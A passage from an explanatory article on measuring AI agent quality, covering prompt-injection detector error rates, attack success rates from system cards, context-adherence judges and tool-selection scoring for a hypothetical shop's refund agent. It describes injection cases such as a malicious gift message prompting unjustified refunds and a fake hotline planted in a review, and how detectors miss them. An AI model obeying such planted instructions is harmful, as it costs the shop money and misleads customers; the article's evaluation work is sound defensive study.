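| 0.51% | Upper end of the 95% interval | 51 | 61% |
| 5% | The LLM judge on Enron emails | 495 | 14% |

The first and third rows show that two false alarms in 1,410 prompts give only a rough estimate of a detector's false-alarm rate. A detector with a rate of 0.51% would still produce two or fewer about one time in 40, and one with a rate of 0.02% would produce two or more about as often. The test result is compatible with any rate in between, so the shop could face anywhere from two to fifty needless reviews a month.

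That interval reflects only sampling error and assumes that the shop's messages resemble the test prompts. The last row shows what might happen if they don't. It combines the sensitivity from Splunk's test with the false-alarm rate of a different judge on different text, so it illustrates how large the effect could be but is not a forecast.

For three other models, Splunk gives only an F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity:

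$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where *TP*, *FP* and *FN* count true positives, false positives and false negatives. GPT-4.1 scores 0.88, GPT-4.1-mini with three polls 0.90, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.94 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.95. The ranking says little about which would suit the shop. On this test set, a detector could reach 0.95 by missing 62 injections and raising no false alarms, or by catching every injection and raising 68 false alarms. In the shop's month, the first would catch about 90 injections with few or no needless reviews. The second would catch all 100 and flag some 480 benign messages, for a precision of 17%.

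### False alarms by the origin of the input

A single false-alarm rate can hide large differences between kinds of benign text. Shire and Kim's most accurate classifier, a fine-tuned version of the DeBERTa language model, had an F1 of 0.988 on held-out test data and flagged only 1.2% of the benign prompts. They then tested it on 1,472 benign prompts that resemble attacks because they discuss security, system prompts or instructions. It flagged 31% of the 872 that came from public collections of prompts and conversations, and 48% of the 600 that the researchers wrote to be difficult. Mislabelled prompts cannot explain these rates, since a second annotator who did not know the original labels agreed with them on 199 of 200 sampled prompts.

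The researchers added 419 hard benign prompts to the training data to try to fix the problem. False alarms fell from 48% to 0.1% on test prompts the researchers had written, but stayed at 31% on prompts from public collections. A supplier could make the same change in good faith and publish the first result without reducing false alarms for its customers. Readers of a reported false-alarm rate therefore need to know where the benign test prompts came from and whether the training data included similar ones.

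Changing the threshold did not solve the problem either. In one training run, about a third of the hard benign prompts scored above 0.9, well above any reasonable cut-off. Across all thresholds and five training runs, none of the three classifiers that Shire and Kim trained reached an F1 of at least 0.95 while raising false alarms on at most 10% of the prompts from public collections.

Format also affects detection, which is a problem for agents because tools often return results as JSON, a structured text format. When the researchers wrapped benign prompts from the hard set in JSON, the DeBERTa classifier flagged 72% of them. Error rates also varied by subject. The word-counting classifier flagged 25% of benign legal texts but almost no medical ones. A DistilBERT classifier caught over 99% of attacks in medical, legal and financial language but only 44% in code.

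These stress tests used single English messages and attackers who did not adapt, so their rates don't predict what a shop would see. Few shop customers write about system prompts, but software developers are more likely to, so a company whose agent helps developers has more reason to worry.

### Long documents

Agents often read far more than a single message, and results from short prompts may not carry over. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested nine detectors on academic papers, résumés, code changes and email threads of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words). They generated 100 documents of each type and added an instruction that claimed to come from someone in authority. The ranges below cover the four document types.

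| Detector | Benign documents flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT classifier; known-answer detection | 100% | 0% |
| DeBERTa classifier; embedding-based detector | 0% | 100% |
| DataSentinel | 54–100% | 0–14% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41–95% | 0–5% |
| Attention Tracker | 23–43% | 0–21% |
| Prompt Guard | 0–4% | 37–98% |
| PIShield | 0% | 13–85% |

The first two rows describe detectors that gave the same answer for every document. Such a detector has perfect sensitivity or perfect specificity but cannot tell injections from benign documents, which is one reason to publish both figures. Results on real documents were similar. The DeBERTa classifier here comes from the security company ProtectAI. A ProtectAI classifier of the same family had caught 86% of injections in Shire and Kim's shorter prompts. DataSentinel had made no errors on the easiest part of Wang and colleagues' benchmark,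 which consists of older attack types in short prompts. On the hardest part, it flagged every benign prompt and still missed 28% of the attacks.

Cutting a document into pieces seems an obvious remedy, but it multiplies the chances of a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of pieces, independently of one another, then a benign document of 50 pieces has a

$$1-0.99^{50}\approx 39\%$$

chance of at least one false alarm. When Liu and colleagues tried it, smaller pieces led to fewer missed attacks and many more false alarms, and no detector achieved a good balance at any size. A company whose agent reads contracts or long email threads should therefore test on documents of that length, with the detector splitting them exactly as it would in production.

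### Measuring whether the agent obeyed

Whether an agent obeyed an injection is often easier to score than whether it detected one, because the tester chooses what the attack asks for and can write code to look for it. DataRobot's canary check searches for a planted string, without using a judge, and counts any appearance as a success for the attacker. It therefore wrongly fails an agent that refuses but quotes the string in its explanation, and wrongly passes an agent that returns nothing.

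Reco, a software vendor, tested the safety of two Anthropic models and found that Claude Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time, against 1% for Claude Opus 4.8. Their safety scores were nearly identical. If the shop's agent returned an empty response after reading a malicious gift message, it would resist the attack but leave the customer without an answer. Testers should record whether the agent completed the legitimate task as well as whether it resisted the attack.

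For an agent with tools, it is usually better to check the tool calls. The shop can count an attack as successful if the trace contains a refund call that the customer's request and the policy did not justify. It should also run the same cases without the attack. Liu and colleagues did this and found that GPT-4o approved 27% of code changes without a planted instruction to approve them, so an attack success rate of 34% on that task would mostly reflect the model's ordinary behaviour.

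Developers publish attack success rates in system cards, the reports on testing that accompany new models. The rates vary widely with the setting. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported no successes in 200 attempts against the model in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without the extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

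A company can't predict from a single-attempt success rate how its agent would fare against an attacker who keeps trying. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.822¹⁰, or 86%, after ten attempts and nearly 100% after 200. The measured 78.6% is lower, which suggests that attacks succeeded easily in some scenarios and failed every time in others.

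More recent cards report lower rates. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gave adaptive attacks on coding a success rate of 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If the 0.41% is a share of attempts, attacks on Fable 5 succeeded an average of 0.8 times per scenario, so quite a few scenarios might still have had at least one successful attack. Anthropic also wrote that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

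OpenAI's updated card for GPT-5.6, from August, separates direct from indirect attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded against the Sol version, compared with 3.77% of indirect attacks. The indirect rates for the Terra and Luna versions were 3.32% and 2.94%. Evaluators should use the indirect rate to judge an agent that reads outside material.

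Even that rate depends heavily on the test. Liu and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 61% for GPT-5.6 on their long documents, compared with 8% with no attack. Much of the difference between the two tests probably comes from the attackers' goals. It may be easier to persuade a model to rate a paper highly, when its job is already to rate the paper, than to make it take an unrelated action. Neither test's success rate estimates the chance that a particular company's agent will be compromised, and both apply only to the model versions tested.

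Fixed test sets also overstate protection against attackers who adapt. Fewer than 5% of attacks in earlier benchmarks succeeded against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, compared with 32% of those from Abdelnabi and colleagues' contest.

### Choosing a threshold and reporting the result

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more attacks but also flags more benign messages. Splunk's metric now returns a percentage instead of a label for the type of attack, so customers have to choose their own threshold. The documentation describes 100% as a 100% chance of an injection, but the published test reports only true and false verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the percentages match actual probabilities. Like a polled judge's score, the percentage is best treated as a ranking rather than a probability.

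The shop can choose by cost instead, as it did when deciding which refunds to review. With *M* now the average cost of a missed injection and *F* still the cost of a false alarm, the expected cost for *N* messages at a threshold *t* is

$$C(t)=N\big[\pi\,(1-s(t))\,M+(1-\pi)\,f(t)\,F\big].$$

Suppose a high threshold gives the error rates from Splunk's test, with 21 missed injections and 14 false alarms in the month. A lower threshold might catch 99% of injections at a false-alarm rate of 5%, giving one miss and 495 false alarms. It avoids 20 misses but adds 481 false alarms, so it is cheaper only if a miss costs more than about 24 times as much as a false alarm. If each needless review uses £4 of staff time, a miss would have to cost more than about £96.

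The attack success rate affects *M* because a missed injection does damage only if the agent obeys it. If the agent obeys one in 20 missed injections and the average loss when it does is £400, a miss costs £20 on average and the high threshold is better. If the average loss is £4,000, a miss costs £200 and the lower threshold is better. Capping the size of refunds could change which threshold is better more cheaply than improving the detector.

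Evaluators should choose the threshold on one set of labelled cases and measure the published error rates on another, because rates measured on the tuning cases will be too low. They should also choose the threshold again after every retraining. When Shire and Kim trained the same DeBERTa classifier five times with different random starting points, the threshold with the highest F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, so reusing an old threshold could change the detector's behaviour a great deal. Shire and Kim recommend including benign messages about security when choosing a threshold, and reporting false alarms on them separately.

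A useful entry in the shop's compliance file might read as follows, with invented figures:

In March the detector scored 9,960 of 10,000 customer messages and 29,500 of 30,000 tool results. It failed on the rest, which the agent received unchecked. At a threshold of 0.6, chosen on February's cases, the detector caught 171 of 200 test injections that had worked on the agent without a detector. It also flagged 6 of 2,000 ordinary messages and 31 of 200 benign messages about security. In 500 indirect attacks on the complete system, each tried once, the agent made an unjustified refund call in 4 cases. It made none in the same cases without an attack. The payment software stopped 3 of the refunds but not the fourth, which was for £40.

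Readers can calculate the uncertainty from the counts, but not from percentages alone. The entry should also name the detector's version, the judge model if there is one, and the definition of an injection that the labellers used. It omits precision because precision depends on how many injections March's traffic contained, which the shop can estimate only by having people label a sample that includes messages the detector passed.

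## Measuring context adherence

Testing the shop's first claim, that at most 5% of responses contain an unsupported statement, requires a metric for context adherence. This metric compares a response with the material the agent had when writing it. It does not check whether that material is correct.

### Support and truth

A statement can be true without support, or have support and be false:

| | True | False |
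|---|---|---|
| **The context supports it** | "We refund damaged goods for 30 days", from a current policy page | The same sentence, from a page that nobody updated when the limit fell to 14 days |
| **The context doesn't support it** | "The money will arrive within three working days", a guess that turns out right | The same guess, when the bank takes five days |

A perfect judge passes both statements in the first row and fails both in the second. An agent that repeats a false or planted document therefore scores well. For example, if an attacker puts a fake refund hotline in a product review and the agent gives a customer the number, the reply is fully adherent.

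Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, scored accuracy and grounding separately. They gave three models tools for listing folders and reading files, and asked where particular functions and classes were defined in 16 Python code repositories. An answer counted as grounded only if every file path, function and identifier in it appeared in a file that the agent had read. With the default prompt, the largest model, Qwen3.5-397B, answered correctly 49.7% of the time, but none of its correct answers counted as grounded. About half of the answers from the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, counted as grounded, but 93% of those were wrong. Typically, the agent had named a file it had opened, but the function was defined elsewhere. The rule probably overstates how many correct answers lacked support, because it doesn't count paths that the agent saw only in a folder listing. Even so, using the grounding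 score as a measure of accuracy would have ranked the models in the wrong order.

Adherence also doesn't measure omissions. Splunk compares it to precision and pairs it with completeness, which it compares to recall. Suppose the policy covers damage for 30 days but requires a photograph. A reply that mentions the 30 days but not the photograph is fully adherent, even though the customer may lose her refund as a result.

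### One verdict or a count of claims

The simplest method is to ask a judge, once or in a poll, for a verdict on the whole response. *Luna-2* (Goel, Dsouza and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Galileo, includes the prompt used for this. The judge must answer *true* if the documents supported the response and *false* if they did not, but the rubric doesn't mention responses that are only partly supported. The prompt tells the judge to answer *false* in unclear cases, so doubtful responses should count as failures.

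The second method splits the response into claims and checks each one. Suppose the shop's agent had put everything into one reply: "Your kettle arrived twelve days ago and cost £40. We cover damage for 30 days, so I have refunded the £40. It will reach you within three working days."

| Claim | Where the support is |
|---|---|
| The kettle arrived twelve days ago | Order record |
| It cost £40 | Order record |
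| The shop covers damage for 30 days | Refund policy |
| The agent refunded £40 | Refund confirmation |
| The money will arrive within three working days | Nowhere |

The score is the share of claims with support:

$$\text{adherence}=\frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}}=\frac{4}{5}=0.8.$$

Checking each claim separately shows a reviewer which sentence to look at, unlike a single verdict. But the score depends on how the software splits the text into claims. If it splits the third claim into "there is a 30-day limit" and "the limit applies to damage", the score rises to 5/6, although the reply hasn't changed. An agent can also raise its score by adding obvious facts from the order record.

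The average also matches the shop's claim poorly. A monthly average of 0.8 could mean that one in five claims in every reply is unsupported, or that a fifth of replies are entirely unsupported. The shop's limit applies to responses that contain any unsupported statement, so it should fail every response that scores below 1. Under this rule, good replies with more claims are more likely to fail by mistake. If the checker wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims, independently of one another, it will fail about 10% of good replies with five claims and 33% of those with twenty.

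A dashboard may show scores from different context adherence metrics on the same scale from 0 to 1, even though they measure different things. A score of 0.67 means that the context supported two-thirds of the claims if the metric counts claims, or that two-thirds of the calls passed the response if the metric polls a model several times.

### Entailment classifiers and small judges

Checking a claim against a document resembles an older task called natural language inference. A classifier takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. If the premise is the refund policy, "we cover damage for 60 days" contradicts it, and "the money will arrive within three working days" is neither entailed nor contradicted. Both claims are unsupported, but a contradiction suggests that the agent misread text it was given,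 so it makes sense to count contradictions separately.

Belyi, Friel and colleagues (2024), in *Luna*, adapted an entailment classifier of 440 million parameters, tiny by the standards of language models. Luna gives every token in the response a probability that the context supports it. Because the classifier can read only a short text at once, the software cuts a long context into windows and pairs each window with the full question and response. If $p_j^{\,i}$ is the support for token *j* in window *i*, then

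$$p_j=\max_i p_j^{\,i},\qquad P_{\text{supported}}=\min_j p_j.$$

Taking the maximum lets different parts of a response draw on different windows. Suppose the order record is in the first window and the refund policy is in the third. Neither window supports the whole sentence "your kettle arrived twelve days ago, and we cover damage for 30 days", so a classifier that gave one verdict per window would flag it for every window. Luna can pass the sentence because it uses the window that best supports each token. A sentence such as "you are still within the refund period" is harder, because checking it requires both facts at once and no window has both.

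Because the method takes the minimum token score, a single unsupported token is enough to fail the response. Errors become more likely with length, since a longer response has more tokens that might wrongly score low and a longer context has more windows that might wrongly score high. On legal contracts, Luna's performance was 13% lower for contexts of 5,000 to 16,000 tokens than for shorter ones, and 32% lower beyond 16,000, though only 78 test cases were that long.

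Luna-2 replaced the classifier with a small language model that answers with one word. The software takes the model's raw scores for the two permitted words, $s_{\text{true}}$ and $s_{\text{false}}$, and converts them into

$$P(\text{true})=\frac{e^{s_{\text{true}}}}{e^{s_{\text{true}}}+e^{s_{\text{false}}}}.$$

The model is fast because it writes no reasoning. Goel and colleagues measured about 150 milliseconds for an input of some 1,250 tokens, against three seconds for GPT-4.1. This speed advantage shrinks as inputs get longer. At 100,000 tokens, which a long agent trace can reach, the three-billion-parameter version took 6 or 20 seconds depending on the hardware, too slow for most live blocking. The lack of reasoning also means that reviewers have no written explanation to check. Galileo says the models work best after training on roughly 4,000 of the customer's own samples, so the error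 rate of an untuned version may be quite different.

Splunk's *Eval-G1 evaluation models* describes a newer small model that also returns one word. Splunk points out that the same input always gets the same answer, "which is what makes a model trustworthy as an evaluator". Repeatability does make audits easier, but it doesn't show that the verdict is right. Splunk's tuning process sensibly starts from experts' labels, but it then validates the new evaluator against an LLM judge and invites the customer to review only the disagreements, so cases where both are wrong in the same way never reach a reviewer.

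### Published error rates

The early results are now mostly of historical interest. In 2023, Friel and Sanyal tested ChainPoll, their polled judge, on two datasets with supplied documents. It reached an AUROC of 0.789, and the next best method reached 0.675. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated response gets a worse score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5. A year later, Belyi and colleagues (who included both ChainPoll authors) compared methods on RAGTruth, a dataset with expert labels:

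| Method | Hallucinated responses caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, one verdict | 97.9% | 46.9% |
| Luna | 86.1% | 52.7% |
| Llama-2-13B, trained on RAGTruth | 80.7% | 76.9% |
| Ragas faithfulness, which counts claims | 44.8% | 62.0% |
| ChainPoll with GPT-3.5 | 40.6% | 54.8% |

ChainPoll missed more than half of the failures on this data, despite its earlier lead. The researchers also chose the thresholds for ChainPoll, Ragas and Luna that gave the best F1 on this benchmark, so those rows probably overstate their performance. The models are long out of date, so I would not use the ranking as a guide to current products. Llama-2's good balance after training on the same kind of data is more likely to carry over, and it fits Galileo's advice about tuning.

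Luna-2's headline result is harder to interpret than it looks. Goel and colleagues report an F1 of 0.95 for Luna-2 and 0.96 for a polled GPT-4.1, on about 4,400 adherent and 600 non-adherent responses. They don't say which class counts as positive. If it is the adherent class, a program that always answers "true" would score

$$F_1=\frac{2\times 4400}{2\times 4400+600}\approx 0.94.$$

That reading seems likely, because three of the seven base models had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 1.00, almost exactly what the always-true program would get. If it is right, the version with the headline score detected only about half of the non-adherent responses.

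Splunk's own test, which Galileo published earlier with the same figures, used 500 adherent and 500 non-adherent responses labeled by human experts. If "true" means adherent, GPT-4.1 correctly flagged 446 of the non-adherent responses (89.2%) and wrongly flagged 51 of the adherent ones (10.2%). Four judge models, including GPT-4.1-mini with three polls, all had an F1 of 0.89 or 0.90, so paying for a larger judge barely improved F1 in this test.

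These error rates would also give an F1 of 0.94 on Luna-2's test data. When seven responses in eight are adherent, F1 for the adherent class is nearly the same for a judge that catches 89% of failures as for one that catches none. A buyer should ask for the share of non-adherent responses that the judge flagged.

Splunk's test also has limits. The data are internal, so outsiders can't check how hard the cases were or how the experts settled doubtful ones. The responses came from systems that retrieve documents and answer from them, which is simpler than an agent's work. Half of the responses were failures, whereas the shop hopes for fewer than 5%. The judge's false-alarm rate of 10.2% is about twice the shop's limit, so the shop can't compare the judge's raw percentage directly with that limit.

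### Choices that move the score

Two careful people can disagree about whether the context supports a statement, because "support" leaves several things open:

| Statement in a reply | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| "You have 18 days left to claim" (the limit is 30 days and 12 have passed) | Unsupported, because no document mentions 18 days | Supported by subtraction |
| "Your kettle qualifies for a refund" | Unsupported, because no document says so about this kettle | Supported by the policy and the order record together |
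| "Please don't use a cracked kettle" | Unsupported | Common knowledge that needs no source |
| "I can't find a delivery date for your order" | A statement to check against the order lookup | A refusal, which passes automatically |

The choice about how to treat arithmetic can change the failure rate by more than the limit. If 2,000 of the month's 20,000 replies contain a correct calculation and nothing else that is disputed, the choice changes the rate by ten percentage points.

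For arithmetic and direct inference, the lenient reading is usually better for a customer-service agent, since customers want to know how many days they have left. Friel and Sanyal also chose the lenient reading, and one of their two datasets consists of questions that require steps such as subtracting one number in a passage from another. This reading makes judging harder because the judge has to do the subtraction correctly.

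Common knowledge needs a clear definition, because "refunds usually take three days" can sound like common knowledge too. Luna's labelling instructions treated transitions and general remarks as supported if they fitted the question and the context. The shop could excuse general remarks, but never a statement about its own orders, prices, policies or timings. Luna's instructions also counted a partly supported sentence as unsupported, which suits a claim about responses that contain any unsupported statement.

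Refusals can raise an agent's adherence score without making the agent more useful. The judge in *ParaAgent* (2026), a method for training agents to use tools in parallel, scores faithfulness separately from whether the tool results were sufficient. An honest report that the tools failed is faithful but incomplete. Without the second score, a company might mistake a rise in refusals for an improvement. When Elkoussy and Perez told their agents to answer only from files they had read or else refuse, the share of Gemma-4-31B's answers that passed the grounding rule rose from 1.6% to about 13%, but 71% of those passes were refusals. Metrics that calculate the share of supported claims have a different problem, because a refusal with no claims scores 0/0 and the software has to assign some value. The simplest remedy is to count refusals and report them separately.

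The last choice is whether one bad claim fails the whole response. In one of Elkoussy and Perez's examples, the agent's answer named 76 files, functions and other items, and the files it had read contained 53 of them. Their rule failed the answer. A metric that treated each item as a claim and scored the share supported would have given it 0.70, which might well pass on a dashboard with a pass mark of 0.7.

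### What counts as context for an agent

An agent's context is less obvious than that of a system that answers from retrieved documents, because the agent has tool results, stored memories, the customer's messages and its own earlier replies. These sources don't deserve equal trust.

The agent's own earlier replies are the most troublesome kind of context. In the kettle session, the agent guessed that the money would take three working days. If the customer asks again and the agent repeats the figure, a judge that treats the whole chat history as context may pass the second reply because the first one supports it. Memory makes this worse, because an agent that saves the guess and retrieves it a week later receives it as a tool result, with nothing to show that it was a guess.

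*Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of the problem by counting only earlier tool results as evidence at each step. The shop could adopt that rule with two changes. The customer's messages should count as evidence of what she reported, though not of what happened to the parcel. A stored memory should count only if the record shows which tool result it came from.

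Software may also cut long traces to fit the judge's input limit or budget, which can cause errors in either direction. If the cut removes the refund policy, the judge will flag a correct statement about the 30-day limit. The judge will also pass a false statement that the refund went through if it can't see a later message from the payment system reversing it. A company can't assume that these errors cancel out, so it should log how many traces the software shortened and report their results separately. It can measure the effect of cutting by scoring a sample of full traces twice, once complete and once cut.

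### Tests on agent traces

Elkoussy and Perez also compared their grounding rule with an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,917 traces. The judge received the question, the full trace and the answer, and decided in five calls whether the trace supported every factual claim. It agreed with the rule on 77.6% of traces, which sounds respectable. The published percentages imply roughly these counts:

| | Judge passed | Judge failed | Total |
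|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule passed** | 47 | 354 | 401 |
| **Rule failed** | 76 | 1,440 | 1,516 |
| **Total** | 123 | 1,794 | 1,917 |

Most of the agreement comes from the 1,440 answers that both failed. Two scorers that failed answers this often would agree on 75.4% of traces by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, which subtracts chance agreement, is therefore

$$\kappa=\frac{0.776-0.754}{1-0.754}\approx 0.09,$$

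where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Elkoussy and Perez conclude that the judge treats passing the rule as necessary for grounding but not sufficient. The counts don't bear this out, since 76 of the 123 answers that the judge passed had failed the rule.

The two scorers disagree partly because they define adherence differently. The rule passes refusals automatically and ignores folder listings, while the judge's prompt accepts evidence from any tool result. Elkoussy and Perez also suggest that the judge drew on its own knowledge of well-known code libraries, which would mean it was partly scoring whether answers were true, not whether the context supported them. Without human labels, we can't tell which scorer was right more often. A company that switched from one scorer to the other would see its pass rate move between 21% and 6%, even if the agent stayed the same.

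Two other benchmarks have an answer key. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into real agent traces, such as a distorted tool result or a plan based on an invented premise, and asked 14 models whether each trace contained an error. The best accuracy was 72.4% in English and 64.6% in Chinese, on test sets where half the traces were clean and an answer of "uncertain" earned half a mark. On ordinary text with inserted factual errors, the best model reached about 84%. Models can spot some errors in ordinary text from general knowledge, but in an agent trace they have to check the steps against each other. Inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones agents make on their own, so these figures are better for comparing the two tasks than for predicting how well a judge will perform in production.

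Badave and colleagues tested a judge on errors that agents had made themselves. Human reviewers, who did not see the judge's verdicts, labelled 225 traces of agents doing industrial maintenance tasks. The reviewers found hallucinations in 68.3% of the traces and the judge found them in 79.1%, with a kappa of 0.456 for their agreement. The published figures imply that the judge caught 141 of the 153 traces that the reviewers had flagged, but also flagged 36 of the 71 that they had passed. This false-alarm rate of about 50% is far above the 10.2% in Splunk's test. Part of the gap may come from the definition of hallucination. Badave and colleagues also count skipped steps and agents acting outside their role, which gives their judge more reasons to flag a trace than one that checks only for support.

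## Measuring tool-selection quality

Tool-selection quality concerns what an agent does while handling a request, whereas context adherence concerns what it tells the customer. The shop's second claim, about refunds outside the limits, covers only results, so an agent can satisfy it by luck. If the agent refunds the kettle without checking the policy, and the policy happens to allow the refund, the records show nothing wrong, but the next refund may break the rules. A tool-selection score should catch the skipped check, but several different measures go by that name, and some miss it.

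### What suppliers count as a good tool call

Galileo's tool-selection score combines the choice of tool and its arguments. The judge should pass a turn if the agent chose the right tool and gave every required argument the right value. It should also pass a turn with no tool call if the customer had no open question, no tool could help, or the conversation already contained the answer. Since the score is the share of "yes" votes, a low score doesn't show whether the agent chose the wrong tool or gave the right tool a wrong value, such as the wrong order number.

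Microsoft's Foundry platform has separate evaluators for these errors:

| Evaluator | What it checks | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Tool Selection | The agent chose the right tools and no unnecessary ones | Pass or fail |
| Tool Input Accuracy | Every argument was correct | Pass or fail |
| Tool Output Utilization | The agent understood the results and used them correctly | Pass or fail |
| Tool Call Success | The calls ran without technical errors | Pass or fail |
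| Tool Call Accuracy | The agent made the right calls with the right arguments | 1 to 5, then pass or fail |

Tool Input Accuracy applies six criteria. Each argument must have a basis in the conversation, the right type, the right format and an appropriate value, and the agent must supply all the required parameters and no unexpected ones. Suppose the agent refunds £400 for the £40 kettle. The call should pass Tool Selection, because a refund was the right action, and Tool Call Success, because the function ran, but it should fail Tool Input Accuracy. An agent could therefore have a "tool success" rate of 100% while refunding the wrong amount every time.

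Tool Call Accuracy combines tool choice and arguments into one score, then converts that score to a pass or fail using a threshold. In Microsoft's sample output for a related evaluator, the threshold is 3. With that threshold, a mediocre 3 and a perfect 5 both pass, so any reported pass rate should include the threshold.

Microsoft's warning about certain tools applies to all five evaluators except Tool Selection. The tools are Code Interpreter, Fabric Data Agent and five search tools (Web Search, Azure AI Search, SharePoint Grounding, Bing Custom Search and Bing Grounding). The shop's four tools are functions it wrote itself, which Microsoft supports. But the warning applies to whole conversations. If the shop later lets its agent search the web, a single search would also put the refund calls in that conversation outside the recommended use. The shop would need another way to score those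 conversations, and should report how many there were.

### One trace under several measures

Suppose the agent should call `get_order`, `check_policy` and `issue_refund`, in that order. Instead it calls `get_order` twice and then `issue_refund`. All the arguments are correct, and the policy does allow the refund.

The simplest comparison counts how many calls match the expected list, letting each expected call match only once:

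$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{matched calls}}{\text{calls made}}=\frac{2}{3},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{matched calls}}{\text{expected calls}}=\frac{2}{3}.$$

Here a "positive" is a correct call, whereas for the detectors and judges it was a failure. The repeated lookup lowers precision, and the missing policy check lowers recall. The two scores are equal, although the repeated lookup wastes a fraction of a second and the missing check could cost the shop money. Some software ignores repeated calls, which would raise precision to 1.

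A judge that scores each call separately can miss the serious error in this example, the missing policy check. Strands Agents' *Tool Selection Accuracy Evaluator*, part of a toolkit for building agents, returns a yes or no for each call the agent made. The judge receives the earlier conversation, so it might reject the refund as premature. But it gives no separate verdict on the missing check, and if it rates the three actual calls as reasonable, the trace gets full marks. The documentation says the evaluator can detect missing calls, but an agent that made no calls would get no verdicts and therefore no failures.

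It helps to compare this trace with a harmless one, in which the agent looks up the order twice but does check the policy before the refund:

| Measure | Policy check missing | Policy check made, order looked up twice |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Recall | 2/3 | 1 |
| Position-by-position match | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Judge scoring each call alone | Up to 3/3 | Up to 4/4 |
| Rule: check the policy before any refund | Fail | Pass |
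| Final state of the shop's records | Pass | Pass |

The position-by-position match compares each call with the expected call at the same position, then divides the number of matches by the number of expected calls. In the harmless trace, the extra lookup pushes the later calls out of place, so the careful agent scores half as much as the careless one. Only recall and the rule clearly rank the careful agent higher. The repeated lookup matters mainly as waste, which an efficiency metric can score.

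### From calls to sessions

A high score per call can hide a poor result per session. If an agent gets 95% of its calls right and a session needs ten calls, then with independent errors the share of sessions free of error is

$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60.$$

To get 95% of ten-call sessions entirely right, the agent would need about 99.5% of its calls to be right.

Real errors are rarely independent, since an agent that looks up the wrong order will probably refund the wrong order too. With 95% of calls correct, the share of error-free sessions could range from 50%, if each faulty session contained a single error, to 95%, if every call in the faulty sessions was wrong. Per-call accuracy alone can't narrow that range, so the shop should count error-free sessions directly.

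### Comparing calls with a reference

Precision and recall count each call as either matching or not, so they need a definition of a match. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used benchmark that checks for matches with code. The software parses each call into an abstract syntax tree, a structured form that ignores spacing and punctuation, and compares the function and its arguments with a reference. The benchmark also includes requests for which the model should not call any function. *Notation Matters* (2026) rates BFCL the most reproducible of the four benchmarks it uses, because the matching avoids the cost and variance of a judge.

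*Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) describes a very strict version of this matching. Items in a list must be in the right order, and when a request needs several calls, one mismatch fails them all. Under these rules, the refund trace would score 0 instead of 2/3.

The reference or the matcher can also be wrong. BFCL stores the acceptable answers for each argument as a list. *Switchcraft* (2026) gives an example in which the correct argument is itself a list of three lists of numbers. The matcher treats the three inner lists as alternative answers, so it rejects output identical to the reference. *Switchcraft* also corrected wrong functions and values in the reference labels of another dataset, CONFETTI. When an agent fails reference tests, someone should read a sample of the failures before attributing them to the agent.

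Exact matching works poorly for values that people can write in several ways, such as dates. LlamaIndex's *Tool Selection Benchmark with 2 LLMs (Gemini Flash and Pro)* therefore uses exact matching for the tool's name and the parameters' names, and asks an LLM judge whether the values mean the same as those in the reference. On 30 cases from a Galileo dataset, the results were:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
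|---|---|---|
| Right tool | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Right parameter names | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Right values | 0.36 | 0.31 |

The software gives a value score of zero whenever the tool or parameter names are wrong, so the last row includes errors from all three stages. Among the cases that reached the judge, value scores averaged about 0.57 for Flash and 0.42 for Pro. Thirty cases are too few to rank the models, but they show how much could be left out by reporting only the first row as tool-selection quality.

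### Comparing the final state

An agent can often reach the right result by several routes, but scoring it against a fixed list of calls penalises all but one of them. Evaluators can instead compare the system's final state with the expected one. EvalScope's *BFCL-v3* describes a benchmark that does this for multi-turn tasks that change data, such as creating a file. Tasks that only read data leave no change to compare, so the benchmark checks whether the trace contains a minimum set of necessary calls and allows extra ones.

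In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 496 traces from four tool-use benchmarks. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 20% of the 200 tasks from BFCL v4 and 9.8% of the 112 tasks from τ²-Bench, which simulates customer-service conversations. Both benchmarks score runs mainly with code. BFCL failed some runs because of differences in punctuation or in parts of the state irrelevant to the task.

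In one τ²-Bench case, a customer wanted to return two orders. The agent transferred the customer to a person without returning either order, and it passed because the database was supposed to stay unchanged. In another, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708 but failed because the software searched its reply for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. Results from the two benchmarks that used LLM judges also differed from the experts' judgments, on 13.5% and 30.5% of tasks, so replacing code with a judge would not have easily fixed the problem.

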